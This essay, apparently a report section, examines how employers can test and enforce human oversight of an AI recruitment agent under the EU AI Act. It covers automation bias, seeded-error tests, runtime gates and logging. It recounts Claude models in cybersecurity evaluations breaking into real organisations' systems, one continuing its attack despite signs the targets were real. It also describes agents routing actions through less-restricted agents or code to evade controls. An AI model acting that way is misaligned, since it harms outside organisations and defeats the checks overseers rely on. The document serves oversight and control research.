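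Employers can easily overlook reviewers' intentions because they assume staff want to do the job well. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who must prevent unfairness in hiring but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. Accountability can also backfire. Having to explain decisions may make reviewers more careful, but if they must file a report only when they override the system, they may let a doubtful output stand to avoid the report.

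Even a little extra work can discourage objections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A recruiter who can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse also has to do more work to object. The employer could make the effort more equal by asking for one line of reasons for either decision. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from approving the AI's output.

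*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the need for information into three parts: the evidence must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and the reviewer must interpret it correctly. Suppose the agent rejects an engineer because it misreads her foreign diploma. If the approval screen omits the diploma, the provider has to change the screen. If the diploma is on page six of a long file, the recruiter needs a better layout or more time. If the recruiter reads the diploma but does not know that it is equivalent to the required degree, the recruiter needs training or a list of equivalent qualifications. The log entry for the recruiter's approval would look the same in all three cases.

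### Automation bias and attention

A recruiter who meets all four conditions at nine in the morning may no longer meet them by four in the afternoon. Automation bias is especially likely when a system is usually right. Sterz and colleagues point out that people then have good reason to turn their attention to other tasks, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness". The recruitment agent is right 49 times out of 50. If six recruiters share the day's 1,200 proposals, each reads 200 and finds only about four wrong ones if she catches them all, so checking can come to seem unnecessary.

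Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to monitoring passively for long periods, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. A recruiter who has not assessed an application from scratch for two years may no longer recognise a bad assessment.

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging output from an AI system that is usually but not always correct, and concludes that helping them is difficult. Explaining the AI's advice is not a reliable remedy either. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on personnel selection in which explanations did not offset the harm from incorrect advice.

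Changing the work itself seems more promising. People who see a score first tend to notice evidence that agrees with it, so Sterz and colleagues discuss withholding the system's output until the reviewer has formed her own view. Doing this for every applicant would take too long, but an employer could do it for a random tenth of the cases, or 120 a day. The employer would also learn how often its recruiters disagree with the agent when they cannot see its answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and dividing long oversight work into shifts.

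### What studies of reviewers have found

Governments began to require human oversight before they had good evidence that people could provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green studied 41 policy documents from around the world. According to Sterz and colleagues, he found that the documents called for limits on fully automated decisions and emphasised human discretion. But he and other critics saw little evidence that people and AI systems reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. Green wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a system before requiring human oversight of it.

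Later research is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught errors by automated systems, and others in which people overrode accurate outputs. Even experts can be misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

Whether human approval catches an error depends largely on whether the error is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Participants did check the code, but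 some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some misread that evidence.

Nothing on a recruiter's screen shows that a rejection was wrong. The experiment suggests that an employer cannot rely on recruiters' confidence or on how busy they look. In interviews before the experiment, several people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they had noticed their own inattention only after something went visibly wrong. One said an invented citation "snapped me out of it". A recruiter may never get such a warning, because wrongly rejected applicants seldom write back.

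A much larger experiment involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asked users to approve its commands one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

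Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

There are reasons for caution about the 13.6%. Anthropic published it to justify replacing most permission prompts with that classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the command. But even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. Turan assumes that the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, which looks far too optimistic for this kind of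 task.

Despite the classifier's result, an employer could not satisfy Article 14 by letting software do all the reviewing, because the article requires oversight by natural persons. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. An automatic check could still help recruiters by flagging doubtful rejections, provided it does not make the same mistakes as the agent.

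### Why an approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in an earlier article that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It infers from the later figure that many users approve by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. But it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of inattention than these percentages.

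The recruitment agent has the same problem. Since 2% of its proposed rejections are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. A reviewer who refuses 24 cases a day at random also approves 98%, but she catches only one wrong rejection every two days on average.

Figures on interruptions are also hard to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic explains that new users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something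 goes wrong.

That explanation is plausible, but it does not show that experienced users interrupt the right steps. According to The Decoder, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. A user who stops the agent out of impatience raises the interruption rate without detecting a problem.

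### Measuring detection

An employer needs two figures to judge its reviewers. The detection rate is the share of wrong rejections they catch, and the false-objection rate is the share of correct rejections they object to. If the recruiters catch 60% of the 24 wrong rejections each day, they stop about 14, and about 10 are still sent. If they also object to 5% of the 1,176 correct ones, they needlessly delay about 59.

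| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong rejections sent | Correct rejections held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 24 | 0 |
| Makes no mistakes | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 24 at random | 98% | 23 or 24 | 23 or 24 |
| Catches 60%, objects to 5% of correct ones | 94% | about 10 | about 59 |
| Catches 85%, objects to 20% of correct ones | 79% | about 4 | about 235 |

Staff must re-examine each objection. At ten minutes per case, the 73 objections from reviewers who catch 60% would take about 12 hours of work a day, and the 256 from those who catch 85% would take about 43 hours. Since a late rejection does far less harm than a wrong one, the employer should tolerate many needless objections, up to the number its staff can re-examine.

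Reviewers who catch more errors are not necessarily better at recognising them, because they may simply refuse more often. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring AI, separates ability from caution. A common measure of ability is:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-objection rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who objects at random has a d′ of 0. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and objects to 5% of correct cases has a d′ of about 1.9, and so does one who catches 85% and objects to 20%. Both distinguish errors from correct cases equally well, but the second is more cautious. A manager could move a team from the first pattern to the second by telling it to object when in doubt. Raising d′ requires something else, such as better information, more time or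 training.

In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests. Those who saw a bare prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of safe ones. Those who saw the most informative screen refused 76% and 14%. The second group was better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones (d′, a measure of this ability, was about 1.8, compared with 1.3), but was also more inclined to refuse. Each group had only 20 people, so these values are rough.

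Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for the two rates. Volunteers with the most informative screen made the right decision in 81% of cases, but half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If recruiters had the same refusal rates and 2% of cases were wrong, their accuracy would be about 86%, while a recruiter who approved everything without looking would score 98%.

### A test with seeded errors

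The employer does not know which of the agent's rejections are wrong, so it cannot calculate the detection rate from ordinary work. It could have an expert recheck a sample of approved rejections, but if recruiters catch 60% of the errors, fewer than one in 100 approved rejections would be wrong. The expert would have to reread thousands of files to get a useful estimate.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output, and regard a reviewer's failure to catch one as direct evidence of degraded judgement. For the recruitment agent, a planted error is an invented applicant, placed among the real ones, whom the agent appears to have wrongly rejected.

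#### How many cases

The employer could add 24 invented applicants a day for 20 working days, half of them wrong rejections and half correct. Each of the six recruiters would see four a day, and together they would spend an extra 48 minutes reviewing them at two minutes each. By the end, the team would have reviewed 240 seeded errors and each recruiter 40. The approximate margin of error at 95% confidence is:

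1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the detection rate and *n* is the number of seeded errors. For a detection rate of 60%, the margin is about 6 percentage points for the team and 15 for one recruiter. The month's results can therefore support a claim about the approval gate, but they say little about which of two recruiters is better. The team's true margin is probably wider, because decisions by the same person resemble one another. Hossain and colleagues warn that treating their 960 decisions as independent would overstate the precision in the same way.

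Seeding fewer errors would make the test take longer, and seeding many more would distort the result. With 12 seeded errors a day, about 3% of the cases are wrong instead of 2%. If half were wrong, recruiters would soon expect errors and look harder than usual, so the test would probably overstate how well they catch errors.

#### What to plant and where

The correct cases should be near copies of the wrong ones, with the applicant's diploma meeting the requirement in one version but not in the other. Different recruiters should see the two versions. If invented files look odd, recruiters may object to both versions, and a high false-objection rate will show that they are recognising test files rather than spotting the error.

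Two experienced recruiters should first assess each file without seeing the agent's recommendation, and the employer should use the file in the test only if they agree. The evidence of the agent's mistake must be in the material that the reviewer normally sees. If the recruiters need ten minutes to find the mistake and the reviewer misses it in two, that is a sign that the employer has allowed too little time.

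The errors should resemble those the agent makes in practice, such as misread diplomas, overlooked experience and criteria from the wrong vacancy. Some should come with a convincing summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that exploit automation bias by showing reviewers harmless-looking summaries. An accidental error by the agent could mislead reviewers in the same way.

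Seeded cases should appear at random times throughout the shift, including the last hour. Comparing the first half of the shift with the second would then reveal a large loss of attention. With 120 seeded errors in each half, though, the test would probably miss a fall of less than about 12 percentage points in the share of errors caught.

The employer cannot use single files to test whether anyone notices a pattern across many applicants, but it could give the person who monitors overall results a set of figures with a planted disparity. The right answer may be open to dispute, however. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an agent that selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so that women's selection rate is 75% of men's. This is unfair by the provider's benchmark, but an overseer who accepts it may have relied too much on the agent or may have a different view of fairness.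 The employer should score only clear errors and discuss disputed cases separately.

#### Protecting real applicants

The employer must never change a real applicant's correct result to a wrong one for the test. Invented applicants should have addresses that cannot receive mail and a marker that recruiters cannot see. The mail server should use the marker to block messages to them, and the recruitment software should use it to keep them off shortlists and out of hiring statistics. When the test ends, someone has to confirm that every invented applicant is gone.

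When reviewers miss a seeded error, the employer should also search for real errors like it. If recruiters miss most of the seeded errors involving diplomas from one country, the employer should re-examine recent rejections of people with those diplomas and reinstate anyone the agent misjudged.

Recruiters should know that the employer plants cases, but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful, which would inflate the result of a single test. If the employer keeps planting cases at a low rate, the extra care becomes part of normal work. Planted cases also give recruiters useful practice with errors. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors in training became better at identifying them later.

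The Act gives no minimum detection rate, so the employer should set its own pass mark before the test. For example, a result of 60% with a margin of error of six points would support the claim that recruiters catch more than half of the seeded errors, but not that they catch two thirds.

### Checklists or experiments

Checklists have the same weakness for testing reviewers as for testing a stop mechanism. One possible item in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs", which an employer could satisfy with a signed training record. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers more probing questions for recruitment systems, including whether the interface reduces automation bias and whether overseers can adjust rankings. But an employer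 could answer all of them truthfully without knowing what share of errors its recruiters catch.

As an alternative, the 2025 paper proposes an experiment in which researchers record whether overseers monitoring a system for a set time detect problems, intervene when necessary and correct bad decisions accurately. Researchers could also compare different screens or working conditions, but a result from one workplace may not apply to another. According to the paper, small companies could struggle with the uncertainty and the cost, and without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because companies can always justify their choices in hindsight.

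It leaves methods between checklists and experiments for future work. A seeded-error test is one candidate, since it takes place during ordinary work and needs only simple statistics. Most of the effort is in preparing the cases, which would take 60 hours at 15 minutes for each of 240 pairs. A provider could prepare a library once and share it with all its customers, but each employer would still have to run the test with its own recruiters, because recruiters differ in workload and experience.

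Checklists remain useful for conditions that someone can verify directly, such as whether a recruiter can refuse to approve a rejection without asking a manager. If she can't, the employer should give her that authority before measuring how many errors she notices.

There is also a commercial reason to test human approval. According to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. An employer that pays for 40 hours of review a day should want to know how well that review works.

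### Who takes the blame

One objection to oversight duties is that they protect companies better than they protect applicants. When a wrong rejection is discovered, the employer can blame the recruiter who approved it, even if she had only two minutes to review it, a misleading summary and 199 other cases that day. Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. They cite a 2019 paper by M. C. Elish on "moral crumple zones", a term that compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Sterz and colleagues report a related criticism, that companies often adopt AI to improve on the decisions of human experts and then rely on the same experts to catch its mistakes.

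Defining the overseer's role more precisely would help somewhat. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who monitors a system, what authority they have and when they must act. When they applied it to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. But if the job is impossible, defining it precisely will not change that and may make it easier to blame the overseer.

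Another reply is to share responsibility with the people who designed the system and the job. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control, and that several people can meet these conditions at once. The provider chose what the recruiter's screen shows, and the employer decided that she should review 200 cases a day, so both share responsibility for what she misses. They caution that their account is moral, not a model for legal liability, though the AI Act also divides duties between provider and deployer. Sharing blame is fairer to the recruiter, but it doesn't by itself help the ten applicants a day who are still wrongly rejected.

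The most convincing reply is to show by testing that people can perform the role, as Green proposed. If trained recruiters catch 90% of seeded errors under normal conditions, the employer can reasonably expect them to do the same with real applicants. If they catch only 15%, a missed error is the normal result of how the employer set up the work, and it would be unfair to treat it as one recruiter's negligence. The employer would then have to change the conditions and test again, or stop using the agent for rejections.

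If managers used the test to rank individual recruiters, it could become a way to assign blame. Each recruiter would be tested on 40 seeded errors, so many of the differences between their scores would be due to chance. Recruiters who feared for their jobs could also raise their detection rate by refusing to approve far more cases, without getting better at telling a wrong rejection from a correct one.

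## Showing that the written controls are enforced at runtime

An employer that tells an authority "a human approves every rejection" needs evidence of what the system did at runtime, as well as test results. The recruitment agent's stop may pass every trial, and its reviewers may catch most of the seeded errors, but neither result shows that a person approved a particular applicant's rejection. Someone may have switched off the approval gate the day before, or the message may have taken a route that the gate does not cover.

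The sentence is reliable only if runtime enforcement supports it. Runtime enforcement is a control that blocks a forbidden action by technical means, regardless of what the agent is told or decides.

### From a policy to a blocked message

The sentence comes from the employer's hiring policy, which binds recruiters and managers but has no effect on software. It can be false from the day a manager signs it, because she may be mistaken about the procedure it describes.

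The provider may then copy the sentence into the agent's instructions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. This is easy to miss in a small trial. An agent that ignored the instruction 1% of the time would complete a trial of 30 rejections without a failure about three times in four. At 1,200 rejections a day, it would send about 12 that nobody had approved.

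Permissions are stronger, because the mail server refuses a request from an agent that lacks them. But the agent needs to send email to acknowledge applications, and a credential that allows this usually lets it send rejections too. The provider can solve this by giving the agent a credential that sends only a fixed acknowledgement text, and having a separate sending service hold the credential for rejections.

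The sending service can then refuse any rejection without a matching approval. At this point the employer has an enforced control, but the sentence can still be false in several ways:

- The agent has a second route, such as the recruitment website or an archived application that triggers an automatic message.
- Another agent has fewer restrictions. The diploma agent may write to universities, so the recruitment agent could ask it to write to an applicant. Besanson calls this "constraint laundering". His remedy is that a helper agent inherits the restrictions of the agent that calls it and acts only with permissions that both have.
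- The gate allows messages when it fails. If the database of approvals stops responding, the service must either block everything or let everything through. A programmer who wanted to avoid a backlog may have chosen to let messages through, in which case a half-hour outage would release 600 rejections.
- Someone changes a setting. A manager might turn off the check for one vacancy to clear a backlog and forget to turn it on again.

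Kaptein and colleagues say that blocking is the only acceptable default where a regulation requires the control. With this default, a fault in the gate halts all the work that must pass through it, so they also recommend backup systems and health monitoring.

Finally, the service should record each rejection it blocks. These entries show that the gate worked on those occasions, but a month without any could mean either that the agent never tried to send an unapproved rejection or that the gate was off. The employer can test the gate by submitting an unapproved rejection for an invented applicant through each channel every morning, and checking that the service blocks it and records the block.

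### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

Anthropic made this kind of mistake in 2026. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well its Claude models could break into computers in invented scenarios. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

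Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. In six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, so the statement in the prompt had been false for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the access.

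The false statement probably made matters worse, because the models generally treated the real systems as part of the exercise. When there were signs that the targets were real, one model continued its attack, another reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and a third stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it was still discussing an independent review when it published its account. Whichever type of failure it was, a network that blocked outside connections would have kept all three models away from the real systems, regardless of what they concluded about their surroundings.

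Anthropic lists several measures that might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs in real time and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. Checking the routes looks by far the most efficient. Only one run in about 23,500 led to an incident, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Trying to reach an outside website from each test machine would have tested the boundary directly. An employer that reads a sample of sent rejections could likewise miss a rare failure, but the unapproved test message each morning directly tests whether the control works.

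The misunderstanding between the two companies could also easily happen again. The recruitment agent's provider may believe the employer's mail server checks for approvals, while the employer believes the provider's software does. Their contract should name the component that blocks unapproved rejections and the company that tests it.

### Turning Article 14 into a checked rule

Besanson's SARC framework is a method for turning legal texts into enforced controls. The company first decides what an article requires of its system in practice, then writes that requirement as a rule with several defined parts. Software checks the rule while the agent runs. The table shows the parts of Besanson's purchase-order rule for Article 14, next to those of a version for the recruitment agent.

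| Part of the rule | Purchasing agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 14 of the AI Act |
| Class | Escalation, meaning that a person must decide | Escalation |
| Condition | The agent tries to create a purchase order of €50,000 or more | The action would end an application, through any channel |
| Place of the check | Before the action | Before the action, in the sending service |
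| Response | Hold the order for up to 600 seconds, and refuse it if nobody decides | Hold the message until the end of the working day, and keep the applicant in the process if nobody decides |

Software must be able to decide whether the condition applies. It can reliably compare an amount with €50,000, but it could miss a rejection that never uses the word, such as "we have moved forward with other candidates". Asking a second language model to classify each message would be slow, and Besanson warns that such a check inherits the unpredictability it is supposed to limit. The provider can avoid the problem by preventing the agent from writing freely to applicants and giving it a single tool for ending an application.

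Besanson tested SARC in a simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, repeated 50 times with different random orders. When the software checked orders only afterwards, an average of 26.8 large orders per 1,000 went through without the required approval. None did with SARC, but none did with two simpler designs either (fixed workflow rules and a general-purpose policy checker), so an employer does not need SARC to block a clearly defined action. SARC also greatly reduced breaches of a spending limit, because only it had a rule that slowed spending near the limit. Besanson acknowledges that another system with the same rule would probably do as well.

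A further simulation allowed for faults, which makes it more informative about real systems. When the check missed 10% of the orders it should have caught and enforcement failed 5% of the time, an average of 3.66 large orders per 1,000 went through. That is about a seventh of the number without a prior check, a large improvement but not the guarantee that "every" implies.

The simulation did not involve a real company or an existing agent framework, and it did not test attacks on the agent. The Article 14 example specifies a 600-second limit for a manager's decision, but the published results do not report how often a request reached that limit or whether a manager would have made a good decision within it.

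Besanson also wrote a program that compares a record of the agent's actions with the rules. It checks that the software applied every relevant rule at a permitted point and gave the prescribed response, and that someone with authority backed each action. An auditor could run it without access to the language model. It found no discrepancies in the simulated records, but this is weak evidence because Besanson wrote both the simulation and the checker. The program examines only actions that appear in the record, so it would miss a rejection that bypassed the gate.

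#### A correct check of the wrong rule

A perfectly enforced rule may still fall short of what the law requires. Article 14(4)(d) says that overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", but the purchasing rule gives a manager that opportunity only for orders of at least €50,000. Proportionality may justify the threshold, but that is a legal judgment that the software cannot confirm. The company, not the Act, set the amount and the ten minutes. Annex III does not list corporate purchasing, so Article 14 would probably not apply to this agent.

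The danger is greater in recruitment, because Besanson's suggested rule for employment systems omits rejections. An employer that adopted it unchanged could let the agent reject 1,200 people a day without review, and the checking program would report no violations. Besanson acknowledges the general problem, calling a system with clean records but a legally incorrect rule "auditable but not compliant".

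He recommends that lawyers and engineers both approve every rule, and that each rule have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a change history. For the recruitment agent, a lawyer should at least confirm the list of actions that count as ending an application, and review it when the Commission publishes its guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Otherwise, a rule based on an outdated interpretation will keep producing records that show no violations.

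### Judging a whole path of actions

Kaptein and colleagues start from the agent's path (the sequence of steps it has taken on a task so far), rather than from individual rules as SARC does. Before each new step, a program they call a policy engine takes four inputs: the agent's identity, its path, the action it proposes, and information shared across the organisation's agents. For each rule, the engine calculates the probability that the proposed action would violate that rule.

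This allows rules that a permission cannot express. For example, the engine could block any rejection for a missing degree if the agent has not opened the applicant's diploma. The proposed message would look the same whether or not the agent had opened it, so the omission shows only in the agent's earlier steps.

The engine combines the results as follows, where *πⱼ* is the probability of violating rule *j*:

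v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If one rule gives 0.2 and another 0.5, the combined score is 0.6. The organisation sets the scores at which the engine pauses the agent, asks a person or blocks the action. The formula gives the true probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Ten rules that each give 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40, which might block an action that no single rule would block. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest running new rules without enforcement at first, to see what they would have blocked.

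One of their example rules blocks an external action by a high-risk agent if no human approval appears earlier in the path. As written, any earlier approval is enough, so if the recruitment agent treats the day's batch as one task, a recruiter who approves the first rejection also allows the other 1,199 to be sent. Each approval should instead cover one message to one applicant, and the sending service should accept it only once.

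Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the engine and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without passing through the engine. They concede that an agent able to write and run code might get around the engine, so enforcement depends on an unproven assumption about the environment. The recruitment agent does not need to run its own code, and removing that ability blocks the most obvious way around the engine.

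They also propose detecting changed settings with a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the agent's definition and changes if anyone alters the prompt or the tools. The engine compares this fingerprint with the registered one at the start of each task. This would catch an unregistered prompt, but not a change made during the task or a change to a setting on the employer's mail server.

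The paper describes a product from Kyvvu, a company two of its three authors belong to, but it presents no experiments and does not measure how many violations the product catches. The product's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is and are not tested probabilities. Both proposals therefore help an employer decide where to put a check and what to record, but neither shows how well the check would work on a real agent.

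### What each kind of evidence rules out

An employer can support its sentence with several kinds of evidence. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Nobody decided that rejections need approval | The software ignores the policy |
| Configuration | The gate was off, or the agent had excessive permissions, when someone inspected the settings | The setting has no effect, another route exists, or someone changed it later |
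| Test result | The gate usually fails in the conditions tested | It fails in other conditions or after an update |
| Production record, compared with other logs | Unapproved rejections went out through the channels compared, during that period | The logs are incomplete, or a fault has not yet occurred |
| Independent check | The company overlooked or concealed a problem that the checker examined | The checker missed something, or the system has changed since |

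The order indicates how much weight to give each kind of evidence on its own, but the weaker kinds are still needed alongside the stronger ones. A test can show in minutes what the gate does when the approval database fails, which nobody could learn from the production record of a month without incidents. Without a written policy, nobody could say whether an unapproved message was a violation.

The evidence in the table does not show that recruiters reviewed the rejections carefully, because a complete record can contain 1,200 approvals by someone who opened no files. Showing careful review requires planting errors among the rejections and checking whether recruiters catch them.

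### What developers disclose

An employer that buys an agent will usually find little public evidence beyond the first two rows of the table. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents up to 31 December 2025. It did not involve testing the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. This appears to be the latest edition, and some of the products will have changed since.

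The index has eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of its 30 agents. Of these 240 fields, 135 (56%) are empty because no public information was available. The developers of 25 agents had published no results of internal safety tests, and only three agents had documented third-party testing.

Stop features are better documented. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. These four may have an undocumented one, and some of the 20 documented stops may not work well. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. An employer using such a platform could not stop an agent from mishandling one vacancy without interrupting work on the others.

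In HubSpot Breeze, a tool for building business agents, users decide whether an action needs approval, and by default it does. But agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. A buyer who read only the default setting might wrongly conclude that a person approves every action.

The index also reports that an outside company tested Breeze's security, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether the testers tried to get an action past the approval step. Before signing a contract, an employer should ask its provider for the missing evidence, including a test showing that the system does not send a rejection without approval.

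### What to record

An employer can create much of the evidence it needs by keeping a good record of each decision. The AI Act requires automatic logs but leaves most of their content to the provider. For each proposed rejection, a useful record would contain the following:

| Item | For the recruitment agent | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The exact message, recipient and vacancy, as the sending service received them | What the agent tried to do, as opposed to its own summary |
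| What the reviewer saw | The version of the screen, the documents it offered and those she opened | Whether she could have noticed a mistake |
| Identity | The recruiter's individual login and the agent's version | Whether an authorised person decided |
| Time | When the request appeared and when she decided | Whether the decision came before the message, and how long she had |
| Decision | Approval, refusal or change, with one line of reasons | What she authorised |
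| Actual effect | The mail server's reference number for the message, or the record of a block | Whether her decision took effect |

The record should also identify the rules and settings in force at the time. Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording the version of the rules at every step so that an auditor can reproduce the engine's decision.

Designers can easily forget to record what the reviewer saw, because the software does not need that information to enforce the rule. Besanson's sample specification records the tool, the authority behind the action, the rule and the operator's decision, but not what was on the reviewer's screen. Suppose a recruiter approves the rejection of an engineer whose foreign diploma the agent misread. From this record, an investigator could tell that she approved the rejection, but not whether the diploma was available to her.

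The approval should also contain a fingerprint of the exact message. The sending service can then check that nobody has changed the text or the recipient since the recruiter approved it.

### Comparing the record with the mail server's log

The approval record lists only the messages submitted for approval. To find messages that skipped approval, the employer needs a log from a system that handles every message, approved or not, such as the mail server. Suppose the agent proposes 1,200 rejections in one day. Recruiters approve 1,127 and refuse 73, but the mail server's log shows 1,139 rejections, 12 more than the recruiters approved.

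| Approval record | Mail server's log | Cases | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Sent with the approved text | 1,118 | Nothing |
| Approved | Sent with different text | 3 | What changed the message after approval |
| Approved | Not sent | 6 | Whether the message is delayed or lost |
| Refused | Sent | 2 | Why the refusal had no effect |
| Refused | Not sent | 71 | Nothing |
| No record | Sent | 16 | How the message avoided the gate |

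The totals differ by only 12, but 18 applicants received a rejection that nobody had approved, and another three received a text that nobody had approved. The difference is smaller than 18 because six other messages are missing. Totals can agree even when some rejections were never approved, so the employer has to match individual messages by reference number and fingerprint.

A mail server normally records the sender, recipient and time of a message, but not whether it is a rejection. So the employer can compare every message sent to an applicant with the approvals and the known acknowledgements, and investigate any that match neither. This is safer than giving rejections their own sender address, because an agent that bypassed the gate might use a different one.

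The comparison would still miss a rejection posted on the recruitment website. The employer can include that website's log, but it may not know every way that rejections reach applicants. It should therefore also check that every application its database shows as closed has an approval. Any closed application without one needs an explanation, however the applicant learned of the decision.

The comparison is most useful if it runs while the agent is working. At 20 messages a minute, a check every five minutes would reveal a failed gate within about 100 messages, whereas a nightly check would find it after the whole batch had gone out. The same software can pause sending as soon as it finds a rejection without an approval.

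### The costs of recording

Detailed records create their own risks. At 1,200 cases a day, six months of records would cover about 156,000 proposed rejections, including applicants' names, careers and diplomas. Kaptein and colleagues note that an audit trail contains the data it is supposed to protect. They suggest splitting it into two parts. Auditors would have broad access to basic information such as times, rules and decisions, but only people investigating an incident could see the contents of files.

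The employer can reduce copying further by storing a reference to each document and its fingerprint instead of the document itself. While it still has the diploma, it can use the fingerprint to prove that this was the version on the recruiter's screen. Once it deletes the applicant's file, it cannot recover the diploma's contents from the fingerprint. The employer should therefore keep the file long enough for applicants to complain and for reviewers to correct mistakes, but no longer than data-protection law allows.

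The records also allow close monitoring of recruiters. Each recruiter handles 200 cases a day, and the records show when she opened each file, how long she took and how often she refused. A manager could use these figures to demand faster decisions, which would defeat the purpose of the approval gate. The times are also poor evidence of attention, because recruiters who knew that the software timed them might leave files open without reading them.

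Removing identities altogether would make it impossible to show that an authorised person made the decision. A reasonable compromise is to replace names with codes, keep the key separately and use it only to investigate a specific case. Managers would see figures for the whole team. The record can also help recruiters by showing that the screen omitted evidence they supposedly overlooked.

A harder problem is that the company being examined usually controls the logs. The organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions and learned of them only because Anthropic searched its own records and told them. A company that did not want to find such intrusions could have chosen not to search.

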